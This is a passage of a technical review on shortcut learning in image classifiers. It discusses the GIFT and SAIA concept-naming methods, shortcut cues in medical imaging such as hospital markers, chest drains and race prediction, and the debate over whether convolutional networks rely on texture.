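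In a revised version from 2025, Zablocki and colleagues also suggest that a larger gap between two figures can indicate a wrong name. The first is the causal concept effect, and the second is the share of images that change class in the expected direction, without subtracting changes in the opposite direction. The two differed by at most 0.5 percentage points for the true rules, but were 42.9% and 43.9% for "red object" and 11.6% and 13.6% for "metal object". The researchers propose discarding candidates whose gap exceeds a threshold.

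The evidence for this is weak. The published percentages are consistent with about 200 test images per rule. If so, the gap for "red object" comes from only two images. In the invented example, all three names have a gap of zero because a perfect editor never changes a class in the wrong direction. The gap may therefore indicate how cleanly the editor handles a concept rather than whether the concept's name is complete.

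### Glasses as a sign of age

Zablocki and colleagues next applied GIFT to a network that labels portraits "old" or "young". Nobody had planted a rule in this classifier, so there was no correct answer to compare the results with. The 2025 revision changed several of the effects. The first column of numbers gives the ratio used as a filter.

| Concept | Ratio | Effect, 2024 | Effect, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
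| Receding hairline | 29.9% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| Wrinkles on the forehead | 26.4% | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| Wrinkles around the eyes | 20.7% | 9.0% | 6.5% |
| Glasses | 16.5% | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Hairline and forehead | 47.8% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Glasses, forehead and eyes | 65.6% | 26.8% | 26.8% |

The filter ranks the four single concepts in reverse order of their effect in 2024. A receding hairline is more closely associated with the label "old" than glasses are, but editing the hairline changes fewer predictions. The filter could also discard a real cue. If most people with glasses in the test images looked young in other respects, glasses and the label "old" might be almost unrelated even if the classifier relied on glasses.

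Glasses are the most likely shortcut on the list, since wrinkles are part of what makes a face look old. In the revised version, 16% of the edits involving glasses changed the class in the expected direction. The net effect was 11.5%, so about 4.5% changed it in the opposite direction. Some of those opposite changes are probably side effects of the editing, which would also cause some of the changes in the expected direction. A control edit, such as replacing one pair of glasses with another, would show how many changes come from these side effects.

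The best combination, at 26.8%, is harder to interpret. In the 2024 figures, the three separate effects add up to 28.0%, so the combination may just change three independent cues at once, although Zablocki and colleagues regard the larger effects of combinations as a better understanding of the classifier. The combined edit also repaints more of the face, and about three quarters of the predictions still don't change. The rules of the CLEVR classifiers were known, so it was clear that failed edits kept the effects low. Here, the edits may have failed, or the unchanged predictions may depend on features that GIFT never named.

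### The planted bias in a driving classifier

The third classifier looks at photographs from a car's front camera and predicts whether the car can turn right. In an earlier project, a team that included Zablocki had deliberately biased it by labelling every training image with vehicles on the left as "cannot turn right", in addition to the images that really deserved that label. GIFT's three strongest explanations for "cannot turn right" were:

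| Concept | Ratio, 2024 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 7.7% | 51% |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 10.3% | 45% |
| Dense traffic close to the car | 14.0% | 27% |

GIFT had found the planted bias, but a broader name, "dense traffic", scored six points higher. An editor prompted to add dense traffic will probably put some of it in the left lane, which triggers the planted cue. It may also put vehicles in front of the car or to its right, where they are a legitimate reason not to turn. The edit would then activate both the bias and the proper rule. It is probably also easier to make, since the editor doesn't have to keep the other lanes empty, and it changes more of the picture. Any of these could explain the higher score, so the score doesn't show that "dense traffic" is the better description.

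A better comparison would use one set of images with traffic everywhere except the left lane and another with traffic only in the left lane. "Dense traffic in the middle lane" had a ratio of only 0.3% in the filter, which suggests that the lane matters, but GIFT never edited images to test this.

The order of the list matters because a reviewer could easily stop at the top line, "The car can't turn right in dense traffic," which sounds like sensible driving. Even the second name isn't quite right, because the training labels covered any vehicle on the left, including a single car, rather than only dense traffic.

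Zablocki and colleagues also compared GIFT with other ways of finding this bias. When language models proposed rules without seeing counterfactual images, none of the rules involved the left lane. In an earlier user study, people who saw only ordinary images and the classifier's answers also missed the bias, while 65% of those who saw counterfactual images found it. GIFT succeeded once, so its result can't be compared directly with a percentage of people. But the differences between the groups suggest that images edited to change the prediction are a better source of names than guesses based on general knowledge.

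### SAIA

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents SAIA, which goes back and revises names that fail a test, whereas GIFT goes through its stages only once. SAIA is an agent, a language model that writes and runs short programs, reads the results and chooses the next experiment. Its programs can run the classifier, retrieve the highest-scoring photographs, generate or edit images, and summarise what several images have in common.

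The agent first lists several hypotheses about which images of an object get high scores, such as "teddy bears in educational settings". It then runs experiments on them until it settles on one. A second copy of the language model then writes 20 descriptions of teddy bear pictures, ten with the proposed attribute and ten without. An image generator makes a picture from each description, and the classifier scores the pictures. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent looks for another pattern in the results and starts a new round. In the teddy bear example, the pictures with the highest scores showed children playing with the bear, so the agent replaced "educational settings" with "child interaction".

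The process stops after at most ten rounds, and most runs need only two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3.

This last check is the main difference from its predecessor, MAIA (2024). MAIA also proposes hypotheses and runs experiments, but it stops at its first conclusion without testing it on a new set of images. For the comparison, Li and colleagues gave a MAIA-style agent the same tools and language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so the results below probably understate what a similar agent could do today.

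Zablocki and colleagues plan a similar loop for GIFT, in which the language model would refine its rules using the measured effects. UNBOX (Carnemolla and colleagues, 2026) and FaithTrace (Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) don't test their final phrases by editing photographs.

### A benchmark of 130 models

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 kinds of planted reliance, including colour, material, setting, and the age or sex of a person in the picture. Each model combines two existing networks, one that detects the object, such as a bird, and one that checks for an attribute, such as a beach background. If the attribute is missing, the model lowers its score for the bird.

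The size of the reduction depends on a strength parameter α, which the paper describes inconsistently. In the main text, the model multiplies the score by α, and a higher α means stronger reliance. These conflict, because multiplying by 0.9 barely changes a score. The appendix describes α = 1 as no reduction but values above 0.5 as a high to extreme reduction. The results make sense if the model multiplies by 1 − α. A score of 0.8 would then fall to 0.08 at α = 0.9, the paper's strong setting, and to 0.4 at α = 0.5, its weak setting.

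Li and colleagues graded the final descriptions in two ways. One is the predictiveness score, the share of correct predictions on 20 new generated pictures, ten that should score high according to the description and ten that should score low. SAIA's average predictiveness score rose over the rounds and was higher than those of three alternatives: a single description based on the highest-scoring photographs, the MAIA-style agent, and the best of ten independent runs of that agent.

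This grade closely resembles the check that SAIA uses to revise its names, so improvement over the rounds is unsurprising. The comparison with the best of ten runs is fairer, because Li and colleagues chose that run by its predictiveness score. SAIA still scored higher, which suggests that revising a name works better than making more first attempts.

For the second grade, GPT-4 read the true description of a model and chose which of two candidate descriptions was closer to it in meaning. It preferred SAIA's description to those of the alternatives at rates of 0.59 to 0.62, a modest advantage over the 0.5 that would mean no preference. Since GPT-4 had to choose one even if both were good or both were bad, these rates don't measure how often SAIA was right.

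### Models with two cues

Li and colleagues built ten more models that each depend on two attributes. Five require both attributes. For example, one bench detector gives its full score only to wooden benches on a beach. For the other five models, either attribute is enough.

| Attributes found | SAIA, both required | MAIA, both required | SAIA, either enough | MAIA, either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
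| Both | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| One | 20% | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| None | 0% | 20% | 60% | 60% |

With five models in each group, 80% means four models and 20% means one, which is still a large contrast. When both attributes are required, images with only one score low, so the final check shows that the name is incomplete. When either attribute is enough, the check works badly. To test "wooden", the generator draws benches made of other materials, and if some of them stand on a beach, they still score high and the correct name appears to fail.

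Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA probably stops once it has found one attribute. That can explain the one model where it missed the second attribute, but not the three where it found neither. For the detector that accepts wooden benches or benches on a beach, SAIA returned "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Park benches are often wooden, and a beach is a natural setting, so this phrase describes many high-scoring images without naming either cue.

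This weakness matters in practice because a classifier with two independent shortcuts, such as the background and the second object in UrbanCars, can behave like these models.

### Cues that have a name by construction

Li and colleagues planted most of the attributes by giving a text prompt, such as "a red bus", to SigLIP, a vision-language model similar to CLIP. For people's age and sex, they used a network that assigns ready-made labels. GIFT's rules for CLEVR were also phrases. Every planted cue therefore has a short name, and the experiments measure how often a system finds an existing name. They don't test what a system would return for a faint pattern of noise or a cue that people only half recognise. SAIA produced a fluent phrase about park benches when it failed, so it would probably produce a fluent phrase for these cues too.

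The descriptions that the benchmark treats as correct have not themselves been tested against the model. When the prompt mentions a beach, SigLIP may be responding to sand or a flat horizon. A system that answered "sand" could then be right about the model and still get a lower score from GPT-4 because its answer differs from the official description.

All 130 models in the benchmark have a planted reliance, and SAIA is instructed to find biases. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often SAIA would report a bias in a model that has none. Adding object detectors without an attribute check would make it possible to measure this rate.

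The language model, the image generator and the classifier may also share associations. Li and colleagues tested this with a tie detector that relied on the presence of a man. They changed the prompts so that the generator drew men in anywhere from none to all of the pictures of "a person". SAIA found the cue every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator drew men more often. The unmodified generator almost always draws a man when the prompt is "a person wearing a tie", so experiments with that prompt would hardly vary the attribute the detector relies on.

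SAIA also got lower predictiveness scores for models that rely on unusual cues, such as a tie detector that favours women. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the language model's learned associations limit the hypotheses it proposes. Success on familiar associations is therefore weak evidence that the system would find a surprising one.

The system's findings on ordinary models rest on a different kind of evidence. SAIA reported, for example, that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. Li and colleagues then collected real photographs with and without each attribute. These are the average scores:

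| Object | Generated images, with and without | Real photographs, with and without |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (CLIP) | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.23 |
| Scientist (CLIP) | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.21 and 0.17 |
| Wine glass (CLIP) | 0.27 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.20 |
| Biker (YOLOv8) | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.18 and 0.03 |
| Pedestrian (YOLOv8) | 0.54 and 0.33 | 0.49 and 0.07 |

All the differences have the expected sign, which Li and colleagues consider strong support. But in real photographs, the gap for wine glasses nearly disappears and the gap for pedestrians doubles. People on a crosswalk may also be closer to the camera and less hidden by parked cars. Painting a crosswalk under a pedestrian, or removing one, would test the named feature without changing the person.

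An investigator can use a system like GIFT or SAIA to produce candidates and then run such edits herself, using different models for describing and editing and having people check the images. To look for a second cue, she can repeat the search using only images that lack the first. With the bench detector, she would confirm "wooden" and then give the agent only images of metal and plastic benches, so that the beach is the only planted cue that can still raise the score.

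## Medical images where the named artifact was only part of the cue

Cutting the copyright tag out of a horse picture stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse. In many medical cases, by contrast, someone noticed a visible artifact, such as a metal marker or a chest drain, but further tests suggested that other parts of the image carried the same information. The unexplained remainder is the shortcut behaviour that persists after someone removes or balances the named attribute.

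In hospital images, the cue is likely to include more than the named artifact, because the scanner, the software, the staff's habits and the choice of patients all leave traces in the same picture, and sicker patients often go to particular machines.

### The metal token on chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at NIH. Knowing the hospital was therefore very useful. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, without looking at them, gave an AUC of 0.861. (As before, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

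The network reached 0.931 on a mixture of new X-rays from both systems. Within each system, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it reached only 0.805 and 0.733. To test whether the network was using the hospital, Zech and colleagues drew training sets with 10,000 patients from each system, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changing only how the cases were divided between the two systems. They then tested each network on a similar mixture and on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

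| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the networks did better on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on and tended to do worse on X-rays from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

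A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and NIH. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, so "metal token" was the obvious name for the cue. But Zech and colleagues concluded that the network didn't need the token, because when they read off a separate prediction for each of 49 regions in its last layer, an average of 35.7 regions identified an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty.

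That conclusion is plausible, but the test can't establish it. Each region in the last layer of such a network receives input from a large part of the picture, so a region over the heart could still be responding to the token in the corner. A better test would be to cover the token in every X-ray and train a new network.

The part of the cue that the named artifact doesn't cover can also be easy to name. A network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error on 6,254 test images. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed, which anyone could have seen but nobody had looked for.

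### Markers, shoulders and borders in COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so every difference between the sources correlated with the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Its performance fell by half on X-rays from Spain.

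Heat maps highlighted the left and right markers, but also the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The researchers then trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. The generators changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also changed the markers and the brightness of the borders.

DeGrave and colleagues tested two of these candidates by editing X-rays. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image and compared the result with 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. Separately, they moved the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where shoulders usually appeared in positive images.

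| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top of a negative image | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

A change of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million. These results are for individual images, so they show that markers and shoulders can affect a prediction, but not how often they decide it.

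The researchers did not test the borders, the diaphragm or the heart separately in this way. The classifier reliably changed its answer for the generated images, but those images combined all the changes, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. The researchers also didn't train a detector on X-rays with the markers covered, which would have shown how well it could perform without them.

DeGrave and colleagues also tried a less obviously flawed dataset, in which positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain. Detectors trained on it also did well on similar images and badly elsewhere. Even the performance that remains at a new hospital may not reflect disease. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, also worked well at new hospitals, and the difference in shoulder position appeared in both datasets.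 They therefore attribute only a minority of the detectors' performance to signs of COVID-19. This inference is reasonable, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining half depends on these shared cues.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* adds sharpness and contrast as candidate cues, neither of which has an outline that a heat map could mark. The method trains a detector to respond to one named cue, checks that it works, and then tests whether it can separate COVID-19 images from the others. The sharpness and contrast detectors could do this in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A positive result shows that a cue is available in the data, but not that a particular classifier uses it. Changing the sharpness of test images would show whether a classifier uses sharpness.

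### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a lung collapsed by air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a tube called a chest drain, so an X-ray with a drain usually shows a patient whose pneumothorax has already been diagnosed. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that most pneumothorax X-rays in its data contain drains, and that the classifier did far worse on the pneumothorax X-rays without drains than its overall score suggested.

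The finding matters for patients whatever the cause, because those without a drain are the ones who still need a diagnosis. However, it does not fully establish that the classifier uses drains. An untreated pneumothorax may be smaller and harder to see, in which case a classifier that ignored drains would show a similar gap.

In a more informative comparison, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that the classifier's confidence in "pneumothorax" was consistently higher for X-rays with drains, in both sexes and in different datasets, even among patients who had no pneumothorax. A small, hard-to-see collapse can't explain the difference in those patients, because their lungs hadn't collapsed.

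But patients with a chest drain are also more likely to be lying in a hospital bed, with other tubes and wires in view, and their X-rays may have been taken with a portable machine. "Chest drain" could therefore stand for a broader cue, such as "patient under treatment". Erasing the drain from an X-ray while leaving the wires, posture and lungs unchanged would distinguish these descriptions. Any excess confidence that persisted would be the part the drain doesn't explain. *RoentMod* presents a generative model that edits existing chest X-rays, adding synthetic signs of disease while preserving the rest of the image. Erasing a drain would require an equally selective edit.

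Testing at another hospital may not reveal this shortcut because, as Zech and colleagues point out, cues that reflect common medical practice may work nearly everywhere. A classifier that relies on drains could do well on X-rays from many hospitals but miss the condition in emergency patients who have just arrived and don't have a drain yet.

### Ink on the skin, and skin without the lesion

Doctors sometimes draw on the skin beside a suspicious mole. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* appears to summarise a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues, in which a network rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when there were markings beside them. Its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly recognised, fell significantly.

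"Ink" accurately names what changed in those pictures, but ink is only one of many possible cues. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) lists hair, frames, rulers, pen marks and drops of gel in a large public collection of skin lesion images, and cites earlier research that found black frames and ruler marks strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A developer who removed the ink would still have to deal with the rulers and frames.

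In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto and colleagues removed information about the lesion step by step, and networks could still predict the diagnosis from what was left. This approach measures the predictive information available outside the diagnostic content without having to name its source.

Removing the lesion in steps matters because a lesion painted black still shows its size and irregular edge, which help doctors recognise melanoma. Successful prediction is good evidence of a shortcut in the surroundings only after both cues are gone. Even then, the experiment shows how much a network could get from shortcuts when it has never seen a lesion. An ordinary classifier may get less from them because it can use the lesion instead. According to *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, later work by Bissoto and colleagues found that existing methods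 for removing bias couldn't handle these shortcuts effectively.

### Race in X-rays

Among medical imaging tasks, predicting race is the one where named cues leave the most unexplained. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally consider this impossible from an X-ray. The researchers treated race as a social category that patients report, and did not assume it corresponds to a biological difference visible in the image.

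Networks recognised race in three large collections of chest X-rays with AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99. The AUCs stayed above 0.91 when a network trained on one collection was tested on another. Networks also recognised race in chest CT scans (AUC 0.96), neck X-rays (about 0.91) and mammograms (0.81).

The researchers had several candidate names for the cue. In their first kind of test, they gave a program only the candidate, with no image, and measured how well the program predicted race.

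| Candidate | AUC from the candidate alone | AUC from images |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | Over 0.95 |
| Recorded diseases | 0.52 to 0.61 | Over 0.95 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 | Over 0.95 |
| Breast density | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |

None of the candidates scores close to the images, but the test covers each candidate only as recorded. Body-mass index is a single number, while an X-ray shows where the fat and muscle are, so a poor score for the index doesn't rule out body shape. Networks still reached 0.92 to 0.99 within groups of patients with similar body-mass indexes, but this is only weak evidence against body shape, because two people with the same index can have quite different builds.

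The second kind of test removed or degraded something in the images. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that the researchers trained a new network on the altered images in some tests and, in others, gave altered images to a network trained only on normal ones. The last two rows come from this earlier version and show how well a network distinguished White patients from all others.

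| Alteration | Network | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Bright pixels clipped to hide bone density | Retrained | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Resolution reduced to 160 × 160 pixels | Retrained | Over 0.95 |
| Noise added | Original | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Image blurred | Original | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Region highlighted by the heat map covered | Original | 0.67 or more |
| One of nine squares blacked out | Retrained | 0.90 to 0.91 |
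| Only one of nine squares shown | Retrained | 0.60 to 0.88 |

The drops in performance after adding noise or blur are hard to interpret. A network that has never seen a blurred X-ray may do badly because the picture is unfamiliar, even if the cue is still there. The retrained networks show more clearly what information remains.

Blacking out any corner made almost no difference, so a marker there can't be necessary. The middle of the nine squares, which contains no corner, gave 0.82 on its own. This is a stronger test than reading off predictions by region in the last layer, because the network never received the rest of the picture. Each square in the top row gave 0.87 or 0.88 on its own, but the bottom centre square gave only 0.60.

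Gichoya and colleagues also filtered the images by frequency, using one filter that kept only the broad shapes and another that kept only the fine detail. Networks trained on either kind of image still predicted race well over a wide range of filter settings. Some images retained so little visible structure that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. The researchers concluded that they couldn't isolate the cue by location, frequency or any of the usual anatomical differences.

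This is strong evidence that no single candidate on their list is necessary, but weaker evidence that the candidates play no part. If bone, body shape and image processing each reveal race, a network can lose any one of them and still use the others. The combined test only partly addresses this, because it used recorded numbers and labels in place of what the image shows. The researchers also acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible after they clipped the bright pixels.

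After training on data in which diseases were equally distributed across groups, the AUC was only 0.75, a figure the article's main text doesn't discuss. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may account for much of the drop. A control trained on an equally small unbalanced set would show how much. Without that control, "disease" looks less thoroughly excluded than the 0.61 in the first table suggests.

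### Acquisition settings as a partial explanation

Later research has concentrated on how hospitals take and process X-rays. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) removed all shapes by reducing each X-ray to a count of the pixels in each shade of grey. A program given only these counts predicted race with an AUC of 0.77 at best. Gichoya and colleagues had found that the average brightness of different tissues predicted race no better than chance. "Brightness" therefore describes part of the cue only if it means the detailed distribution of grey shades rather than an average.

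The counts don't isolate the scanner's settings, because a larger body also changes how much of the picture is light or dark. They don't account for all of the networks' performance either, since networks score well above 0.77 with whole images.

Lotter tested the settings more directly. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that these parameters affect the predictions and that mitigating their effect reduces underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of a model to miss disease more often in some groups of patients. If so, naming only part of the cue can still be useful in practice.

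*RadDiff* (2026) uses a language-based system to describe how two sets of X-rays differ. The researchers trained a vision transformer to predict race from 15,000 chest X-rays, divided equally among Asian, Black and White patients. They then compared the X-rays it confidently classified as White with those it confidently classified as Asian. They conclude from the descriptions that non-biological factors largely drive the predictions. The evidence doesn't support a claim this strong, because the descriptions only show what accompanies a confident prediction, and a language-based system will tend to find differences that are easy to put into words. Changing the described features and measuring the prediction again would test the claim.

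Results for heart ultrasound suggest that the answer may vary with the type of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos but predicted race less well, and the results didn't carry over reliably to other institutions. The researchers attribute the limited success in predicting race to known confounders.

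Acquisition settings do not yet explain several findings on chest X-rays. Networks still performed well when Gichoya and colleagues restricted the data to one type of equipment or one hospital, and they also worked on images from hospitals that were not in their training data. Settings could explain this only if they varied with race within hospitals, and in similar ways at different hospitals. Gichoya and colleagues thought this unlikely for two of their collections, because all the patients were imaged in the same places and "presumably independently of race". Lotter's result is a reason to check that presumption, and so is the Mount Sinai case, where the researchers did not know that two departments had different scanners.

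### Whether a diagnostic model uses what it contains

A network may be able to read race from an X-ray without using it to diagnose disease. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect diseases, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race. The modified network identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. The original network's features therefore contained information about race, but its last layer may have given that information little weight.

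Hill and colleagues showed in 2024 how easily networks find such information by training them to predict from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer or avoided refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the accuracy for beans as moderate and the heat maps as spurious. A knee presumably doesn't show what a person eats. The networks more plausibly picked up signs of the clinic or the patient's background, which can affect both the diet and the image. If so, "knee" would correctly describe where the heat map was bright but wouldn't identify the cue.

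Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, propose a way to connect what a network contains with what it does. They train a network with two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for an attribute such as age. Both outputs use the same earlier layers, and training adjusts these shared layers by

diagnosis gradient + λ × attribute gradient

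A positive λ makes the attribute easier to read from the shared layers, and a negative λ makes it harder. The researchers train networks with different values of λ and measure how well the attribute can be read from each one and how much its diagnostic quality differs between patient groups.

Suppose a model misses disease more often in older patients than in younger ones. If the gap is 3 percentage points when age is barely readable, 8 points with ordinary training and 14 when age is easy to read, the model is probably using age as a shortcut. If the gap stays at 8 points throughout, it probably has another cause, such as poorer images of older patients. Brown and colleagues found cases in radiology and dermatology where shortcuts did not cause the unequal performance.

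The test requires a label for the attribute, so it can't find a cue that nobody has recorded. It also compares newly trained networks, and suppressing one attribute may make them rely more on another, as happened with the background and the second object in UrbanCars. Age affects the risk of many diseases, so a model that uses it isn't necessarily making a mistake. The test suits the narrower question of whether an unwanted difference grows as networks encode the attribute more strongly.

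### How to test for a remainder

The medical cases suggest a procedure for any named artifact. Take the metal token as the name and the hospital as the confounder, meaning the factor that links the artifact to the diagnosis:

1. Remove the token from every X-ray, and make a control set by covering an equally large area elsewhere.
2. Run the original diagnostic network on both sets. The difference shows how much this network depends on the token.
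3. Train a new diagnostic network on X-rays without the token, and test it on a set where the hospital no longer predicts the disease.
4. Train a separate network to predict the hospital from X-rays without the token. An AUC above 0.5 on new patients means that something else still reveals the hospital.
5. Narrow down where the information is, for example by training on single squares, on grey counts or at low resolution.
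6. Vary how strongly the hospital predicts the disease in the training data, as Zech and colleagues did, to find out whether diagnostic networks use what remains.

The second and fourth steps answer different questions, and a developer needs both answers:

| Original network without the token | Hospital predictable without the token | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Much worse | Yes | It used the token, but a new network could use another cue |
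| Much worse | No | The token carried most of the information |
| Unchanged | Yes | It may use another cue for the hospital |
| Unchanged | No | It probably doesn't rely on the hospital |

Removing the artifact must not leave a new cue behind. If one hospital puts its token in the left corner and the other in the right, a grey box over each token still reveals the hospital. Covering both corners in every X-ray avoids this. A retrained network can also infer that there was a drain from the smooth patch left in its place. If the network fails to predict the hospital, it may have had too few examples, so the investigator should plant a faint artificial cue of known strength and check that a network trained the same way detects it.

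*Mask of Truth* tests for shortcuts by masking different parts of medical images and measuring how well networks still perform, and it shows that this works better for some images than for others. For chest X-rays, the results gave strong evidence of shortcuts. For retinal photographs used to detect glaucoma, performance gave no sign of one, but the researchers warn that a network may look at the correct region and still use the wrong feature there.

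Hospital records may not help with the search either. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that comparing patients by recorded attributes misses failures caused by unrecorded properties of the signal. Grouping images by a network's internal features can also fall short, because training encourages the network to discard variation that doesn't help with the task. An investigator who can't name the remainder from the records can still report its size and which squares or frequencies carry it.

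## Whether "texture" describes what convolutional networks use

Snow, a copyright tag and a chest drain are things a person can point to. Researchers also name cues by the kind of visual information involved, and the best-known example is "texture". Convolutional networks apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture. According to a widely accepted account, those trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, while people recognise them by shape. Later experiments that removed texture in different ways have reached conflicting conclusions.

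### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018) made pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, and the textures from 48 other pictures. For objects without a distinctive surface, they chose pictures of many copies of the object, so the "bottle texture" shows many bottles side by side. All four networks in the experiment had classified every source picture correctly.

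There were 16 categories and 1,280 combined pictures, of which 1,200 had a shape and a texture from different categories. The researchers counted how often an answer matched each one and calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network's answer matches the shape in 150 pictures, the texture in 450 and neither in 600. Its shape bias is 150/(150 + 450), or 25%, because the other 600 answers don't count.

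| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks classify objects by local texture rather than overall shape, and suggested that this may be a shortcut. They attributed the reliance on texture to the training data, not the architecture. To test this, they repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures. The trained network had a shape bias of 81%.

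A control experiment without style transfer filled the outline of one object with the texture of another. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these pictures, an early sign that the result depends on how the conflict between shape and texture is created.

### Objections to the test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a forced choice between texture and shape shows which cue wins when they conflict, but not how much a network needs each one. Suppose the right texture adds 5 to a class's logit, the right shape adds 4, and all other classes stay below 3. Texture wins every conflict, but the network can still recognise an ordinary object from its shape alone.

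Style transfer also changes more than texture. Burgert and colleagues show an image of a boat, repainted with a chair texture, that still contains the contours of chairs. The repainting transfers colour too and covers the background as well as the object, so the texture class occupies more of the image than the shape class does.

The human result also has problems. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes. Some textures were also hard to recognise, and people are unlikely to choose a texture they can't identify. When Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in these pictures, they got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. However, Geirhos and colleagues found that people favoured shape even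 when told to ignore it and name the texture.

Counting only the answers that match the shape or the texture can hide most of a network's behaviour. When Kim and colleagues allowed any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as an answer, convolutional networks matched the shape in 4% of pictures and the texture in 21% on average, so about three quarters of the answers matched neither. The ratio of shape to texture answers is also the same for a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right as for one that gets 80% and 20%.

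Kim and colleagues therefore show each cue alone. Their shape pictures are white contours on black, and their texture pictures consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. The score for a picture is 1 if the right class comes first in the network's ranking, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. These are the results for three versions of ResNet-50:

| Training | Shape bias in cue conflict | Average score, contours alone | Average score, texture alone |
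|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| To resist adversarial examples | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Modern recipe with mixed images | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The network trained to resist adversarial examples has more than three times the standard network's shape bias, but it recognises contours less well. The modern recipe improved recognition of both contours and textures but barely changed the shape bias. The two score columns are less comparable with each other because the contours and textures come from different classes, such as hourglasses for contours and strawberries for textures.

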